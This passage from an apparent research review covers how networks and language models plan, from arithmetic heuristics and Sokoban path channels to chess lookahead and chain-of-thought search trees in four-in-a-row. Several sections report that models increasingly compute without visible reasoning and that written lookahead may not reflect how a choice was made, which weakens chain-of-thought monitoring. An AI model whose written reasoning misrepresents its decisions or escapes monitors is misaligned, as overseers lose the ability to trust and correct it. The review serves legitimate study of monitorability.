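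The benefit varied a lot on other problems. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target number, predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy only from 60% to 65%. On a logic task, where the model must choose true or false for each variable so that all the given conditions hold, accuracy rose from 10% to 87%. Some large models, including DeepSeek-V3, use a form of multi-token prediction in training.

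### How far the layers could reach

These limits are all far below what a transformer could do with ideal weights. Ma and Sojoudi proved in November 2026 that a transformer with *k* ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead before each move, which is 2 steps with three layers, 5 with five, and 33 with eight.

The proof constructs such a network. Its first two layers collect, for each node, the set of nodes one step away. Each middle layer then doubles the reach by joining these sets, much like the path-merging that Saparov and colleagues found. The last layer checks which of the current node's unvisited neighbours have the target within reach and moves to one of them. If none do, the network continues an ordinary depth-first search, writing down each move.

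The check gives only a yes or no, so the network may choose a longer route even when a shorter one is within reach. The construction also lets every position in the input attend to every other, whereas most language models let a position attend only to earlier ones.

Even so, 33 steps is far more than the three that the eight-layer transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* learned. Ma and Sojoudi did not show that training would find the deeper network. Their proof about learning covers only a two-layer network that imitates written-out searches. Together, the two studies suggest that the main obstacle for small networks is finding the right weights.

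### Models released since April 2026

Newer models can do considerably more without writing out their steps. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of problems. The model was told to answer immediately and produced no hidden reasoning. One set required chains of up to ten lookups, each depending on the previous result. Astra got every problem in that set right, compared with 63% for the earlier GPT-5.5.

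Tracing a branch back from its target is also a chain of lookups, so Astra would probably exceed GPT-5.4's seven steps on star graphs. The lookup result doesn't establish this, because on a star graph the model must also work out that it should start from the target. But the result is strong evidence that seven steps is not a lasting limit on language models.

Astra was less impressive on problems that can't be reduced to one chain. It solved 70% of problems from the Tower of London, a planning puzzle, up from GPT-5.5's 37%. On sudoku, where one choice restricts many others, the score rose only from 25% to 31%. The problem sets differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but following a long chain is clearly a different ability from choosing among many interacting possibilities.

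The same analysis estimated how long a person would need for the problems that Astra can solve half the time without writing down any steps. Its best guess was 15 to 40 minutes, against about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Astra's figure is rough because it had nearly perfect scores on ten of the problem sets. To get a usable estimate, the analysis added ten imaginary sets of much longer problems and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to about 19.

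The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found a similar jump in mathematics. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The models AISI had tested before could do this only for problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

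This matters for overseeing AI systems because people and monitoring programs often read a model's chain of thought to see what it is planning. *The Depth Ceiling* took its results as support for this practice, since a model that can't plan far ahead internally has to write its plan down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

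Extra text can also help a model even when it contains no reasoning. In the September tests, Astra solved 77% of competition mathematics problems when it answered immediately. When the testers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, its accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers were irrelevant to the problems, but they gave the network more positions at which to compute before answering.

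## What has been found inside networks that plan

A network that plans without writing down its steps still leaves a record in its *activations*, the numbers each layer computes and passes on. Researchers interpret them in three main ways.

In *probing*, researchers train a small classifier to predict some fact from the network's activations, such as the move a chess program will make after its next one. A good score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In *activation patching*, they run the network on two slightly different problems and copy some activations from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the network was using the information in those activations, though this method can miss information that is spread across many places. In *ablation*, they switch off a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and measure how much performance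 drops. This shows that the network depends on the component but not what the component does, and part of the drop may occur only because such zeros never appeared in training.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

The best-known evidence that networks use collections of rules comes from arithmetic. Arithmetic has a general procedure, taught in school, so researchers can ask whether a network has found that procedure or something else. It is not planning, however, because a sum has no actions to choose and no goal state to reach.

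Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models answer questions such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, their main example, patching identified a part of the network that accounted for 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave to the right answer. Within that part, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to get sums right. (A neuron here is a single activation within a layer.)

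The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to at least one simple rule. Some neurons responded when one of the two numbers was in a certain range, and others when a number was even. One responded to subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range.

Suppose, for example, that three such rules apply to 226 − 68. One adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, and another to every answer from 140 to 160. The third responds to the final digits of the two numbers, 6 and 8, and adds a point to every answer ending in 8. Only 158 gets all three points, so the network answers correctly although none of the rules computes the answer.

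When the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on the sums covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It did not fall to zero, partly because other rules still favoured the right answer. On average, more rule-following neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But on the sums it got wrong, these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

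Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) dispute this account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They propose that models add with a general procedure, the "Clock" algorithm, which represents numbers as points on a helix and adds them by rotation, much as moving an hour hand three hours on from 4 gives 7. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, because a neuron that responds to a number's last digit could implement a separate rule of thumb or part of a rotation. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) traces multi-digit addition through the layers of Llama-3-8B in an attempt to connect the two accounts.

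*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) extends the original finding to sums written in symbols, in words and as computer code. Among the neurons that Llama-3-8B used for all three forms, 54% followed the same kind of rule in each form for addition, but only 20–25% did for the other operations. This is more agreement than chance would produce, but the differences suggest that some rules depend on how the problem is written. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that a collection of rules of thumb also predicted models' comparisons of quantities better than the correct rule did. It adds that the same model may contain both these rules and an exact computation.

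### Building a path in Sokoban

The most detailed evidence of internal planning comes from a type of network that plays Sokoban. It is *recurrent*, meaning it carries a memory from one move to the next, and it runs its three layers three times before each move. Researchers train it by reinforcement learning, without giving it a program that predicts where the boxes will go.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, counted a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict whether the network would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board alone, so the network had already computed much of the answer. The predictions joined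 together to form routes from boxes to targets.

The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activations to favour the long route. The player took the long route in 90–99% of trials, depending on which layer they edited. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the edit succeeded in 56–81% of trials. Random edits of a similar size succeeded in at most 34%. These results show that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples of the network dropping a blocked route and forming another. But the plans also became more accurate when the player had to stand still for five moves before starting, as one would expect if the network was improving them step by step.

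In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a network of this type builds its routes. Its memory has 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number for every square on the board. The researchers identified 59 as *path channels*. In a path channel for "right", a high number on a square means that a box or the player will later move right from there. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10%, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41%.

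The network lengthens a path with *plan-extension kernels*, which are small grids of weights that pass a high number from one square to the next. For example, if a corridor has squares numbered 1 to 7, with a box on square 2 and a target on square 6, the box has to move right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. In simplified form, the network first marks square 2, where the box is, and square 5, which is next to the target. One kernel then extends the path forwards from 2 to 3, and another completes it by extending backwards from 5 to 4. Other kernels turn corners, but they are weaker, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

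Walls produce negative numbers. When a path runs into a wall, the kernels carry the negative number back along the path and erase part of it, which lets another path grow. In one level, a path growing backwards from the target went past the correct turning, took a later one and hit a wall. The negative number spread back, and the path then took the correct turning. When the researchers forced the number at the wall to be positive, the finished plan went through it.

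If two directions compete on the same square, each reduces the other's number until the stronger one wins. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and kernels. Some behaviour remains unexplained, including what determines when the network switches between boxes and why moving the player by one square can change which plan it picks.

### Sokoban levels unlike those in training

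All the training levels had four boxes on a board of 10 by 10 squares. Bush and colleagues give examples of the network forming sensible plans on levels with extra boxes, and on levels where walls appear or disappear during play. Since the network builds each path from local steps, it doesn't need to have seen the whole layout before.

The network has more trouble with larger boards. Taufeeque and colleagues designed a zigzag level that can be any size, and the network solved it only up to 15 by 15 squares. The numbers in the path channels fade as a path gets longer, and the network never had to sustain such long paths on its small training boards. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2, it solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. Larger increases could leave the plan stuck in a loop. So the network was using a form of search even on the boards where it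 failed, but training had limited the search's range, as it had for the path-merging networks of Saparov and colleagues.

### Looking ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with an external search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single forward pass. The paper used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network did not, because these were likely to require looking ahead.

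In these puzzles, a probe predicted the player's second move, the one after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. The researchers also patched the square where this second move would land. On average, this did as much damage as lowering the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Patching most other squares did much less damage.

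Jenner and colleagues showed that Leela looks ahead along one line of play, but a search also has to compare alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether Leela does this, using positions with two roughly equally good moves. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made Leela favour the first move of the other, as expected if the network were comparing them. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves. But the mechanism varied with the type of position. One component mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, and much less in other positions. Cruz could not rule out that the network was using sophisticated pattern matching instead of planning.

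Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move, as if the network had stopped there. In many of these puzzles, an earlier layer had produced the winning move and a later layer replaced it. They collected 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier tests on them. The signs of looking ahead remained but were somewhat weaker.

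A preference for safe play seems to be the main reason Leela loses these solutions. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers edited a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the edit, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before, so the edit must do more than recover solutions the network had already found.

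The result fits the ecological account well, because safe moves usually work in ordinary games and puzzles are collections of exceptions. Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether Leela's training would have rewarded the wrong moves. Leela is trained to imitate its external search's choices, and on the forgotten puzzles an average of 93% of the search effort went to the winning move. Training on these positions would therefore have taught Leela the winning moves, but the positions had probably never come up in training.

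*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested another chess network on two variants: Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and Horde, which gives one side a mass of pawns. The network reliably made legal moves even in positions very unlike its training data. It only partly adapted its strategy, though against players on the website Lichess it was nearly as good at Chess960 as at ordinary chess.

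### What fine-tuned language models learn about the world

One language model can plan for a task that another does without planning. To write a line that rhymes with the previous one, a model can choose the rhyming word in advance or find one when it gets to the end. Earlier work found signs of advance planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, but *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, succeeded at the same task by improvising. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) argues that claims of planning in language models need evidence both that the model holds information about its future output and that it uses this information.

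Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, tested whether models that learn to produce plans also learn how the world of the problem works. They fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and on a delivery problem. Although they trained the models only on valid plans, probes distinguished legal from illegal next actions almost perfectly. The state was harder to decode. In Blocksworld, a probe could identify whether the robot arm was empty, but not reliably which block was on which.

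The researchers also tested whether a model gave every legal action a higher probability than every illegal one. They compared models trained on random walks, on random walks that never return to an earlier state, and on solutions from a classical planner. A random walk takes legal actions at random, and the state where it ends becomes the goal. The table gives the Blocksworld results for models that wrote only actions.

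| Training plans | Problems where all legal actions outranked illegal ones | Goals reached with 6 blocks | With 8 blocks | With 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks without repeated states | 36% | 53% | 6% | 0% |
| Classical planner's solutions | 9% | 59% | 14% | 6% |

The models that ranked actions best on familiar problems never reached the goal on problems with more blocks, even though over half of their plans for these larger problems contained only legal actions. The models trained on a classical planner's solutions ranked actions worst but did best on the larger problems, although their results varied widely between training runs. Their poor ranking doesn't mean they lacked the information, because a planner's solution contains only one action at each point, and training on it does little to make a model assign any probability to the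 other legal actions.

Probes could still identify legal actions on the larger problems, whichever plans the models had trained on, so the models still held information about the rules when their plans failed. Emami and colleagues did not test whether the models used this information to choose actions, so the probe results are not evidence of search.

### Searches that contain shortcuts

These findings make it hard to sort networks into those that search and those that use rules of thumb. Even a hand-written search algorithm usually relies on a heuristic function to decide what to examine first. Taufeeque and colleagues list four components of a search: a representation of states, a model of what each action does, a rule for what to examine next, and a way to choose between plans. A network could learn a shortcut for any of these components.

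The Sokoban network uses a heuristic shortcut to choose between plans. It normally takes the shorter of two routes without comparing their lengths. The routes grow at about the same speed, so the shorter one usually connects first and suppresses the other. To test this, the researchers gave the network two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network took the longer one. The shortcut works well in ordinary play because both routes start from nothing.

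When the Sokoban network's tendency to go straight on leads it the wrong way, the harm is limited, because the network can erase a path that hits a wall and try another. Leela's bias toward safe play has its strongest effect in the last layers, when little of the forward pass remains to correct it. When Sandmann and colleagues restored Leela's external search, the program solved the forgotten puzzles if it searched for long enough, but it had to search longer because the last layer favored other moves.

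## Whether written-out search determines the move

Before moving in a game, a language model may use its chain of thought to list several possible moves, predict the opponent's reply to each and plan its response. But it could write all this and still choose its move on some other basis.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether the written search determines the move. They used four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a grid of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square. Language models' training data probably contains much less about this game than about chess, so the models are less likely to play it from memory.

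The tournament had 27 entrants, and each pair played four games. GPT-5 and two other models entered twice, at different levels of reasoning effort. For 13 entrants, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only summaries of the reasoning were available. The analysis therefore covers the 9,696 chains of thought from the other 14 entrants, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

### From text to search tree

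GPT-5 turned each chain of thought into a tree of the moves mentioned in it. The first level holds the moves the player considered making, the next holds the opponent's replies, and so on. Each level is one *ply*, or one move by one player.

To check the trees, a person drew 140 of them by hand. The hand-drawn and original trees had a similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical, on a measure from *ReJump*, another method for turning reasoning into trees. They had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of cases, and most differences elsewhere in the trees were small.

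The longest line of moves in each text averaged only 1.78 plies, and the averages for individual models ranged from 1 to 3.48. Estimates for people playing the same game are 4 to 6 plies, though they come from a different method.

Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also won more at high reasoning effort than at medium. Its weights were the same, so the extra reasoning probably caused the improvement. When Chen and colleagues used breadth (the number of first moves considered) and depth together to predict win rates, only breadth was a significant predictor. This is weak evidence that depth doesn't help, because there were at most 14 data points and models with broader trees tended to have deeper ones too.

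### Predicting the move from the tree

A stronger test is whether the deeper parts of a tree help to predict which move the model plays. To find out, the researchers needed a heuristic function to score each board. For a board on which the opponent moves next, it is

*h* = *w*₀(*c* − *c*′) + Σ *w*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − *C* *n*′ᵢ).

*c* measures how central the language model's pieces are, and *n*ᵢ counts its patterns of type *i*. The four types are two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three pieces, and four in a row. A pattern counts only if it could still become four in a row. *c*′ and *n*′ᵢ are the same measures for the opponent, and the *w*s are weights. *C* scales the patterns of whichever player moves next, so it multiplies *n*ᵢ instead if the language model moves next.

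Suppose the opponent has three in a row with an open end, and the language model can either block it or build an open three of its own. If three in a row has a weight of 5 and nothing else matters, building scores 5 − 5*C* and blocking scores 0. The function therefore favours blocking when *C* is above 1, but below 1 it favours building, and the opponent wins on the next turn. So a player who scores only the board right after each move can still respond to threats. Language models whose choices implied a higher *C* won more often.

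Chen and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a move from these scores. The *myopic* rule scores the board right after each first move in the tree and ignores everything deeper. The *full-tree* rule scores the boards at the ends of the written lines and works backwards, assuming that each player picks whatever is best for them. The *discounted* rule gives a board *s* the value

*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ)*h*(*s*) + γ*B*(*s*),

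where *B*(*s*) is the highest value among the next boards in the tree if the language model moves next, and the lowest if the opponent does. A board at the end of a line simply gets its own score, *h*. Setting γ to 0 gives the myopic rule and setting it to 1 gives the full-tree rule.

Suppose a text considers two moves, A and B, and two replies to each. The table shows a made-up score for each resulting board.

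| First move | Right after the move | After one reply | After the other reply | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −4 | 1 | −4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The myopic rule scores A at 3 and B at 2, so it selects A. The full-tree rule scores each move by the opponent's reply that is worst for the language model. This puts A at −4 and B at 1, so it selects B. The discounted rule scores A at 3 − 7γ and B at 2 − γ, so it selects B whenever γ is above 1/6.

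Each rule makes the probability of a move proportional to *e* raised to its value, so even the best-scoring move is not certain. The myopic rule gives A a probability of 73%, and the full-tree rule gives it 0.7%. If the language model plays A, that is strong evidence for the myopic rule over the full-tree rule. The researchers chose the weights separately for each rule and each language model, to make the model's actual moves as probable as possible, and then compared how well the rules predicted its moves.

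The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 language models with enough data. On turns where only one rule predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. In tests on artificial choices generated from each rule, the method identified the right rule for 12 of the 13 models, so it can usually tell the two apart.

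The result was slightly less clear when Chen and colleagues scored the boards with a more general set of features. The myopic rule still did better for every model, but γ stayed above zero for three of them. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.44 for the same model at medium effort, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. Any of these values would change the choice from A to B in the example, so deeper moves may have some influence on these models.

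The comparison may also be somewhat biased against the full-tree rule. The 140 hand-drawn trees contained 800 first moves but only 186 replies, so at least three quarters of the first moves had no reply. The full-tree rule scores those moves before the opponent has answered and the rest afterwards, when a move will often look worse. If a language model searches its preferred move most deeply, the rule will tend to predict a different move, even if that search determined the choice.

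The trees also helped predict choices by showing which moves a model considered. A rule that ignored the text and scored every legal move predicted the choices less well than the myopic rule, especially for models that considered only a few moves. For these models, much of the decision depends on which moves they consider.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

To test whether the written reasoning causes a model's choice or only predicts it, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of the reasoning from three of the language models and had them choose again. Claude Opus 4.7 first labelled each paragraph by its role and by the future moves it contained. The researchers then gave each model its own edited text and allowed at most 64 more tokens, so that it couldn't reason at length again before answering.

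The table shows how often each of the three models changed its move. The last column is a control, in which the researchers edited the text about the largest branch the model had rejected.

| Text the model received | Chosen move's branch edited | Rejected branch edited |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the final decision and the branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, with paragraphs only about first moves restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
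| The same, with paragraphs only about the opponent's replies also restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing only the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves, so the models were not simply copying their last paragraph. Removing the chosen move's branch had a large effect, which is good evidence that the text influences the choice. But the models still picked the same move 40–68% of the time, perhaps because the description of the board was enough to suggest it.

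Restoring the shallow paragraphs almost completely undid the effect, and adding the opponent's replies made hardly any further difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that shallow evaluation drives the choice and that deeper lookahead has a negligible effect. The last step tests depth only narrowly, because it restored paragraphs that discussed only the opponent's replies and left out those that followed a line from the model's move through several replies. However, the models kept their original move at least 95% of the time without the omitted paragraphs, so they did not need to reread the deeper analysis to reach the same choice.

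A model may still have needed its deeper search when it first chose the move. The researchers would have restored a paragraph such as "this move looks strong" as shallow text because it mentions only the first move, even though it could be the conclusion of a long analysis in earlier paragraphs. The experiment can't distinguish a model that never used its deeper search from one that used it to reach a verdict and then relied on that verdict. Researchers could separate these cases by changing the outcome of a deep line and having the model write the rest of its reasoning again.

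In a related navigation experiment, *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced a model's written reasoning and found that its decisions changed. To check that the model wasn't just copying phrases such as "turn right", the researchers also kept the reasoning plausible and reversed only the direction it recommended. The model then generated less accurate paths, so its output depended on the conclusion in the text.

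Written reasoning can also improve a choice even when part of the reasoning is wrong. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) measured a model's beliefs about its opponent in a repeated game before and after it reasoned. Against an opponent that played at random, the probability of the best action rose from 32% to 87%, although the model identified the opponent correctly only 26% of the time after reasoning.

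### Why a model might not use its own lookahead

Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, which could all be partly true. One is that transformers may be bad at passing values back up a tree. In the example, the model has to find the −4 in the text, identify that reply as the one the opponent would choose, and lower its estimate of A. This may be difficult when the relevant sentences are scattered through thousands of tokens.

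Another possibility is that models have learned a different rule, such as responding to the most obvious threat. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found something similar in three small language models that they trained on tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning. The training greatly improved the models' play, but the middle layers of the best model came to distinguish positions mainly by how far the game had progressed, and much less clearly by strategic situation, such as having to block a threat. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is only suggestive for the much larger models in the four-in-a-row tournament.

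A model may also be right to ignore its deeper predictions. Suppose it has a 20% chance of getting the board wrong each time it predicts another ply. After four plies, the chance that the predicted board is right is 0.8⁴, or 41%. A score for that board may be so unreliable that using it would make the choice of move worse. The same trade-off made the lazy rule about the two towns' temperatures better than averaging a few days of readings.

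These two explanations imply different remedies. If models can't pass values back up the tree, they need training in how to use the search they have written. If their predictions are unreliable, they need to track the board more accurately, and they should ignore the deeper moves until they can. Measuring how often the imagined boards are wrong would help decide between the explanations, but Chen and colleagues don't report this.

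A model could also look ahead inside its forward passes without writing anything down, and the fitted rules could miss this because they use only the moves in the text. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* trained probes on the hidden states of language models to look for such planning. It found a short horizon there too, with the models mostly working from one step to the next.

### How far ahead people look

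Chen and colleagues contrast their result with human planning, where they say expertise rests mainly on deeper search. The estimate of 4 to 6 plies comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). The researchers couldn't observe their participants' search trees, so they wrote a program that scores boards, explores likely continuations and sometimes overlooks a pattern. They then adjusted its settings for each participant until its moves matched that person's as closely as possible. They measured planning depth as the length of the best sequence of moves in the program's tree.

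The program correctly predicted 41% of the moves that people made when playing each other, far more than random guessing would. It also predicted moderately well how long people took over a move and which squares they looked at. A version without search predicted their choices less well. This is reasonable evidence that people search, but the depth is less certain. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that the estimated depth of 4 to 6 is higher than people's own reports and some earlier estimates. Their program often continues searching after its choice has stopped changing, and when they gave it a rule for stopping earlier, the estimated depth fell.

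The figures for people and language models measure different things, because a person may consider a line without mentioning it, while the figure for a language model counts only the moves it writes down.

There is better evidence that planning depth increases with practice. In one experiment, 30 people played over five sessions, and their average Elo rating rose by 90 points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Deeper planning was an important part of the improvement, but these figures don't support the claim that it was the main part. Another experiment gave people 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They planned further ahead with more time but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

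Gobet and Waters (2023) note in *Searching for answers* that psychologists have long debated whether experts mostly recognise patterns or mostly search further. These results suggest that the two are hard to separate, because a player who recognises patterns faster can examine more positions in the same time and so search deeper.

People seem to search much less when a game is new. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, made up 121 board games, most of them unfamiliar to the participants, by varying the board size and the rules for winning. In one experiment, 302 people played 40 of these games and tic-tac-toe, playing each only once. The researchers compared their 9,892 moves with the predictions of two programs. One program looks one move ahead and scores how much the move advances the player's goal or blocks the opponent's.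 The other looks about five moves ahead and scores the boards in a more sophisticated way.

The one-step program predicted people's moves better than the deeper program, assigning them about 1.7 times the probability on average. It also evaluated about 1/500 as many boards. Its advantage was smaller late in a game, when there are fewer possible moves and thinking further ahead is easier. It also did worse on some unusual games, such as those in which the first player to complete a line loses. Because the two programs scored boards differently, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search depth, but it suggests that beginners normally search shallowly.

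The language models in the tournament may be more like these beginners than like practised players. They started every game with the same weights, so they could not improve from one game to the next. Like beginners' moves, their moves are easiest to explain by a shallow rule, although some of the text they wrote resembles an expert's analysis.

Thinking further ahead also takes people time and effort, and they adjust to this as resource rationality predicts. When people must click to reveal each future reward on a branching route and wait after every click, they look where the information is most useful. They compare the first steps of several routes when the largest gains and losses are all on the first step, but tend to follow one route to its end when these are all on the last step.

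Chen and colleagues suggest that training does little to remove reasoning that has no effect on a language model's choice, so models can keep writing it. Collins et al. (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* that the amount of computation reasoning models use to judge a game varies widely and is hard to predict.

Problems that a one-step rule can't solve would give a clearer comparison between people and models. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people must collect every gem on a grid without visiting the same point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solves some of these problems but leads to a dead end in others, where the player has to plan two to eight gems ahead. A suitable four-in-a-row position would be one where the most attractive move lets the opponent create two threats at once, since the player can block only one.

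### Guessing early and reasoning late

Earlier language models also relied on shortcuts when many steps remained in a problem. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2024) tested four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on problems like this one: "Peggy has 5 apples. Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. How many does Judy have?"

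The shortest solution finds Peggy's number (5), then Walter's (7), then Judy's (9). After the first step, a model could continue with either Judy's mother or Walter. The mother's apples are irrelevant, but the sentence about her contains the name in the question. Such overlaps misled the models. When the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to ordinary school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM 2 used it 18% of the time. This rose to 58% when the sentence shared a name with the question. For GPT-4, the figure rose from 21% to 36%.

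Aoki and colleagues then gave the models five-step problems. They supplied the correct steps up to some point and recorded whether the model continued with the right sentence or a misleading one. The models picked the misleading sentence more often when more steps remained, and this was clearest for PaLM 2 and GPT-4. They concluded that the models could track only a limited number of steps ahead and used superficial cues when the answer was beyond that range.

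In the apple problem, writing helps because each correct step leaves less to work out, until the model can identify the sentence it needs. Writing out a line of play in a game doesn't help in the same way, because however long the line is, the model must still use the result at its end to choose the first move.

### Reading the reasoning to oversee a model

Chen and colleagues warn against treating a chain of thought as a transparent record of how a model decided. If a model can write out a structured search without relying on it, a person or program that reads only the text may miss what drives the behaviour. For example, a reader might trust a move because the text traces its consequences several plies ahead, when the model would have chosen it based on the next board alone.

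The deletion experiment also gives some support to monitoring models by reading their reasoning. Removing the text about the chosen move changed up to 60% of choices, so this text often mattered. A monitor that read it would see which moves the model considered and its immediate reasons for them. The deeper analysis is a less reliable guide. How far this applies beyond four-in-a-row is unknown, and the study could not examine models whose developers release only summaries of their reasoning.

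Chen and colleagues propose training models to use the lookahead they write, instead of rewarding them only for good results. They expect this to improve planning and make the written lookahead a more accurate account of how the model chooses its move, but they have not tried it.

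## How frontier models handle renamed, larger and restructured problems

In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues released PlanBench. Models often wrote plans for it that looked reasonable but contained an illegal action or missed the goal. Models did even worse on "Mystery" Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with new names for the actions and relations.

Kambhampati concluded that language models can't plan by themselves, though they can write heuristics or formal models for a conventional planner. On this view, a language model retrieves something that resembles the plans in its training data and has no internal representation of how actions change the world.

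The obvious remedies helped little at first. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) recounts that worked examples of step-by-step reasoning helped in Blocksworld only when they were narrowly tailored to the problem. Models' plans got worse when they criticised their own work, but improved with a reliable external checker. OpenAI's o1-preview did clearly better but was still unreliable on larger and renamed problems.

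Kambhampati's claim fitted the evidence of its time, but newer models' results contradict it. Of the 360 competition-style tasks that Corrêa and colleagues prepared, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Many of these tasks are far harder than PlanBench's Blocksworld problems, which never need more than 16 steps. Language models can now plan, in the sense of producing valid plans for hard problems. Kambhampati's explanation could still be partly right, because a model might retrieve a rule from its training data and then apply it.

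### Replacing the names

Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains and made a copy of every task with the names replaced by random strings. Each model had one attempt per task and could not run code. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Any valid plan counted, however long.

| Planner | Solved with original names | Solved with random names | Change |
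|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Every model in the table did worse with random names, so the original names must have helped. But the best model did only slightly worse, and it stayed within three tasks of Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

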